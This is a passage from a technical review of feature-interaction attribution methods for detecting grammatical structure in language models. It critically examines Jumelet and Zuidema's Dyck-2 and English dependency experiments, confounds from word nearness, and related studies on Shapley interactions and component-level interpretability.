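Group Ablation's perfect score on Dyck-2 is hard to reconcile with the method's formula. As in the earlier "([])" example, swapping one matching pair for another doesn't lower a perfect recogniser's output, so partners should rank last, with an ARR near 0. The reported 1.000 makes sense only if Jumelet and Zuidema reversed the ranking and treated the smallest drop in output as the strongest interaction. A reversal would also explain the perfect score on the identity rule with well-formed samples, where the first two symbols are replaced with another matching pair.

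It does not explain the result with corrupted samples. There, the replacements for the first two symbols never match, so the output always drops by 1. If we replace the first symbol and a later one instead, the new first symbol matches the second in a third of cases, so the average drop is 2/3. The printed formula should then give an ARR of 1, and the reversed ranking an ARR near 0. The reported score is 0.53, which fits neither. Using the full second difference instead of the drop also predicts an ARR of 1.

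Jumelet repeats both the formula and the scores in his thesis without mentioning a reversal, so the published descriptions don't settle whether there was one. The code released with the paper should show what was computed. Until someone checks it, Group Ablation's scores are poor evidence that a simple drop in output reveals grammar. The same problem affects the English experiment, where Group Ablation scored highest. It does not affect SII and STII, since their results agree with their formulas.

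### Networks built by hand

Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand instead of training them, to avoid doubts about what they had learned, and used them to test five single-feature attribution methods. One network took the beginning of a bracket string as input and output the next closing bracket, using a stack of unclosed brackets. After "[([]", for example, the answer is ")". The three methods based on derivatives gave every bracket a score of zero, because the network was saturated and tiny changes to its input had no effect. Only layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, reliably highlighted the matching bracket when there was one.

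Two of the other networks used different methods to detect whether a string contained certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at some point by a "b". One used counters, and the other was the state machine that returned to its start state when given zeros. They classified every string identically, but their attribution scores were very different.

Hao tested the scores by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until none of the pairs remained. With Integrated Gradients scores, an average of 47.5% of the letters had to be removed for the counter network, close to the best possible result of 42.7%. For the state machine, 94.9% had to be removed, hardly better than the 96.1% for random scores. A method can therefore work on one network and fail on another that gives the same answers.

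Jumelet and Zuidema consider the architecture unimportant because their methods treat the network as a black box. That is reasonable for SII and STII when the replacements are real symbols, since these methods then depend only on how the network responds to ordinary strings. It is less convincing for zero baselines and derivatives, which depend on how the network responds to inputs that are not strings.

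Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object to grey boxes more generally. They argue that a network with perfect accuracy may not use the features the researchers designed for it, since different solutions can be equally accurate. In one experiment, the designed features were objects in the centre and at the edge of an image, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only those at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects no importance would have failed a test based on the design. The counting shortcut raises the same problem for Dyck-2.

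Zhang and colleagues therefore design both the data and the network. They admit that such networks may not be representative of trained ones, so they use them only to find faults. A method that fails on a network whose workings are fully understood cannot be faithful in general, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is. Hao's bracket network would be a useful addition to the grey-box tests of interaction methods, because it certainly uses a stack.

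Natural data can cause problems that neither kind of test covers. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied five attribution methods on networks that classified photographs of cats and dogs. They found that the methods highlighted a watermark mainly because it was visually prominent, almost regardless of whether it had been useful for the task in training.

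## Tests on English, and whether the results carry over

English has no complete grammar to check the interactions against, so Jumelet and Zuidema compared them with the output of a parser. They used RoBERTa-base, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, then trained further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. The sentences labelled unacceptable in CoLA contain an error of syntax, meaning or word form.

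Doing this well requires a good deal of grammatical knowledge. RoBERTa did it imperfectly, with a Matthews correlation of about 0.70 (1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing), so it is not a grey box.

### Interactions between words and their heads

Jumelet and Zuidema left out sentences of more than 14 tokens and sentences with words that RoBERTa splits into several tokens, which left about 60% of the validation split. They used spaCy to produce a dependency parse of each sentence. For every word except the root of the parse, they ranked its interactions with the other words and looked up the rank of its head. The table gives the resulting ARR for each method and baseline.

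| Baseline | SII | STII | Group Ablation | Integrated Hessians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero vector | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.702 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.757 | 0.516 |
| Words sampled by frequency | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.518 | – |
| Words sampled jointly | 0.696 | 0.658 | 0.491 | – |

The sampled words came from 100,000 sentences in Google Books. Archipelago is missing because it puts each word in only one group, but several words can share a head. The full Hessian would have required too much computation.

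The best ARR, 0.757, is well above the roughly 0.5 that random scores would give at any sentence length. In a 14-word sentence, an ARR of 0.757 would mean that about three words ranked above the head. The true number for sentences of that length is probably higher, because ARR fell as sentences got longer (for Group Ablation with the padding token, the rank correlation was −0.38). Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising, since a longer sentence has more words that might interact more strongly than the head. But ARR already adjusts for the number of words, so the decline means that the method places heads relatively lower in longer sentences.

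They also compared ARR with the model's prediction of whether a sentence was acceptable, and found a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.036). They conclude that the structure they extracted only partly drives how the model handles the sentence. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because the correlation is with how acceptable the model rated a sentence, not with whether the rating was correct. Unacceptable sentences may also have a lower ARR because a parser can't reliably identify their structure.

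There are two reasons not to rely on the best score. First, the tests on artificial languages revealed uncertainty about how Group Ablation ranks its results. Second, Group Ablation mixes the words' separate effects with their interaction. When it ranks the partners of a given word, that word's own effect is the same in every pair, so a partner can rank high just because it is important on its own.

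In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "mixed" is the head of "I", "sugar" and "into". Suppose a model only adds up the effects of the words, and "mixed" has the largest effect, followed by "sugar", "butter" and "into" in any order. Group Ablation would score 0.80 or 0.83 on this sentence, although the model has no interactions. SII and STII subtract the words' separate effects, so the 0.746 for SII with a zero baseline is better evidence. But converting the summed effects into a probability also creates interactions, and these can be largest for the most important words. Ranking the words by ordinary single-word attribution would have been a useful control.

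### How much of this is nearness?

Words tend to be close to their heads, and words close together tend to interact more, as Saphra and Lopez found in an LSTM. A method could therefore score well above 0.5 without responding to grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema do not report what score nearness alone would get.

Their example of a high score is the sentence about butter, on which Group Ablation with the padding token reached 0.93. The table below shows the result of instead ranking the six other words only by how close they are, giving tied words the average of their ranks. This calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper.

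| Word | Head | Relative rank of the head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | mixed | 1.0 |
| the (first) | sugar | 0.9 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.5 |
| into | mixed | 0.2 |
| the (second) | butter | 0.9 |
| butter | into | 0.8 |

The average is about 0.72. If the parser attached "into" to "sugar" instead of "mixed", it would be 0.83. Group Ablation did better than nearness on this sentence, but the sentence was an example of a high score. Across all sentences, the methods' scores are close to what nearness gives here.

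Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence on nearness in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, using a different way of linking words. They masked a word and measured how much its predicted probability depended on another word in the sentence. They did this for all pairs, built the tree with the strongest total dependence, and compared it with dependency parses of Wall Street Journal text derived from human annotation. Depending on the language model, between 38% and 48% of the links were correct, compared with 22% for random trees and 49% for simply joining each word to the next.

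Models trained with syntax in mind did no better, and neither did a version that predicted parts of speech instead of words. DistilBERT's trees did show some sign of reflecting syntax and not just how close words were to each other. They recovered 24% of the true links between words that were not neighbours, compared with 10% for random trees.

The 49% also means that about half of the dependency links in this text join neighbouring words, which allows a rough estimate of the ARR for nearness. In a 14-word sentence, a neighbouring head gets a relative rank of about 0.96. Even if nearness did no better than chance for the other heads, the ARR would be about 0.73. This is only a guide, because newspaper text differs from CoLA's sentences, but the English scores could be largely or entirely due to nearness.

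### Comparing words at the same distance

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) controlled for distance in a later study, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. Naomi Saphra, who had led the LSTM study, was one of the senior authors. The team measured STII in GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and in BERT, which fills in masked words. They estimated STII by sampling, using Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens.

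Interactions weakened as the two words got further apart and as the pair got further from the word to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that matched on both distances. Within each group, they correlated interaction strength with the number of dependency links between the words. A negative correlation means that syntactically closer words interact more strongly.

For GPT-2, all the significant correlations were negative, ranging from −0.05 to −0.09. Even the largest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so the relationship is consistent but weak, although the paper's introduction calls it a "strong correlation". For BERT, the significant correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.04, and about half were positive. RoBERTa is the same kind of model as BERT, which is a further reason to doubt that RoBERTa's ARR of 0.746 would stay as high if distance were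 controlled for. The comparison is indirect, though, because judging a whole sentence is a different task from predicting a word.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) had come to the opposite conclusion about the two models in an earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. They reported negative correlations for both, stronger in BERT, and suggested that masked models learn a more hierarchical structure. In 2025 they wrote that their results fit earlier findings that models predicting the next word handle syntax more consistently.

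Both versions used GPT-2, the same version of BERT, the same collection of text and the same parser. The clearest difference is that the first cut the text to 50 tokens and the second to 20. The first also replaced removed tokens with the padding token, while the second does not name a replacement where it describes the models and data. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the way of estimating STII. The 2025 paper conjectures that BERT's results are mixed because masked models may handle position in a less intuitive way, but it doesn't mention the reversal. Until the reversal is explained, it is hard to conclude which kind of model relies more on syntax.

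The result for idioms is more stable. Singhvi and colleagues found that, in both models, words in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs at the same distances. The effect was stronger for expressions like "close call", whose meaning does not follow from the words, than for those like "near miss", where each word keeps its meaning. Both kinds consist of words that often occur together, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. The 2024 version had already reported stronger interactions within idioms, although in GPT-2 only when the words were further apart or further from the predicted word.

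This matters for the test with RoBERTa, where ARR may be low because the model combines words for several reasons, not because the method fails.

### The attribution generalisation problem

Jumelet and Zuidema had hoped that the artificial languages would show which methods to trust on English, but several results reversed. With zeros as the baseline, SII scored 0.555 on Dyck-2, barely above chance, but 0.746 on English, its best result there. Group Ablation with jointly sampled replacements fell from 0.938 on Dyck-2 to 0.491 on English. For all three methods that used both kinds of sampling, joint sampling worked better than sampling each symbol by its frequency on Dyck-2, but worse on English.

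They suggest a vector of zeros is closer to a neutral word for RoBERTa than it was for the small networks. Group Ablation may have fallen because replacing any two words of a short sentence with random ones usually makes it unacceptable, so the output drops by much the same amount for every pair.

A method may be faithful on small artificial tasks, but nobody knows whether it is still faithful on a large language model. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. They say their own results could mean either that the artificial tests don't predict how well a method works on English, or that they do and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than expected.

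The second reading would explain why no method came close to a perfect score on English, but not why the zero baseline improved or why the order of the baselines changed. If the model only used less dependency structure, the good baselines should still be the better ones. The first reading therefore seems at least partly right. A third possibility is that much of the English score reflects nearness rather than the use of dependency structure.

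The experiments also differ in too many ways to show what caused the reversals. Those on artificial languages used tiny LSTMs trained from scratch, took the links from the grammar itself, and, for Dyck-2, drew replacements from the training data. Those on English used a large pre-trained transformer, took the links from a parser, and drew replacements from books. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore say it would be premature to give up on artificial tests, and propose studying which properties of a task matter.

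For now, someone with a new model has no sound way to choose a baseline. They cannot use the one that did best on Dyck-2. If they want to test whether the model's interactions match a parse, they also cannot pick the baseline that best matches a parser, because that would be circular.

### A larger artificial language

Jumelet and Zuidema next made the artificial language more like English. For *Transparency at the Source* (2023), they had a program derive a PCFG from 500,000 parsed sentences taken from a collection of books. An ordinary grammar of this kind might contain the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, which makes "barked" as likely to follow "the cat" as "the dog". The program therefore repeatedly split the grammar's categories into more specialised ones and kept the splits that described the sentences better. This turned 96 categories into 718. The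 finished grammar had about 2.5 million rules, compared with four for Dyck-2.

Jumelet and Zuidema used the grammar to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained small versions of several language models on them, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest perplexity any model could reach. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between. The minimum for predicting the next word was 183.1, and the GPT-2 model reached 192.8.

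The generated text is still simpler than English in some ways. Jumelet reports that a GPT-2 model trained on the original sentences had a much lower perplexity, 115.0, which suggests that the grammar lost some of the cues that make real text predictable.

Jumelet and Zuidema used probes rather than feature interactions to look inside the models. A probe trained on one model's internal vectors identified a word's part of speech with about 90% accuracy. The probe tended to do worse when the model's predictions were further from the grammar's. In his thesis, Jumelet calls combining this set-up with feature interactions a natural next step, and suggests varying the grammar's complexity to see how faithfulness changes as the model becomes less accurate.

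Such an experiment could help decide between the two readings of the English results. The grammar gives the exact probability of each word given all the others, so one could swap words in a sentence and compare the interactions in the grammar's predictions with those in the model's. This would avoid assuming that the strongest interactions should fall on dependency links. It would also show how much of the interaction between neighbouring words would appear in a perfect model of the language. A mismatch could still come from the model's errors, but here one could measure them directly.

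### Words or components?

By the end of his doctorate, Jumelet doubted the approach itself, writing in 2024 that the decision to look for hierarchical structure through feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". Other researchers had since made rapid progress in explaining behaviour through a model's internal components, and he thought faithfulness problems might be less severe with that method. He still thought attribution had strong explanatory value because it describes a model at a higher level of abstraction.

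*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, includes a task much like Dyck-2. They split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple parts and looked for the ones the model needs to close a bracket. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the correct closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one important part lowered this to 0.158, removing another instead lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then shifted probability to other closing symbols, as if it still represented that something was open but not which kind of bracket.

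The second difference can be computed for parts of a model as well as for words. Here it is 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.192, so the two parts contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Unlike a word interaction, this result comes with an account of where in the network the effect arises and how information about the open bracket gets there.

But the result here also depends on how things are removed. When Bushnaq and colleagues used a lenient way of removing the parts that seemed unnecessary, 14 parts were enough to predict the bracket. When they chose the removals to do as much damage as possible, the same 14 parts failed completely, and a set that passed this stricter test had 158 parts. An explanation in terms of components can therefore also look convincing while leaving out most of the computation, but their method has the advantage of testing for this.

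Attribution to words has become harder to interpret because current models write long texts instead of giving a single judgment, and each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a model answering 120 questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. The question also shaped those words, so its share doesn't capture all of its influence. When Nguyen held the words already written fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.63 between the old and new rankings.

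The ranking also changed when the score measured effects on a word's probability instead of on the raw number the model computes it from. This choice should matter even more for interactions. If two words each double a probability and together quadruple it, they interact in the probability but not in its logarithm. RoBERTa's task had one output per sentence, so it raised fewer of these questions than a study of grammar in a text-generating model would. Such a study would have to specify which prediction it explains, on what scale, and whether words the model has generated count as features.
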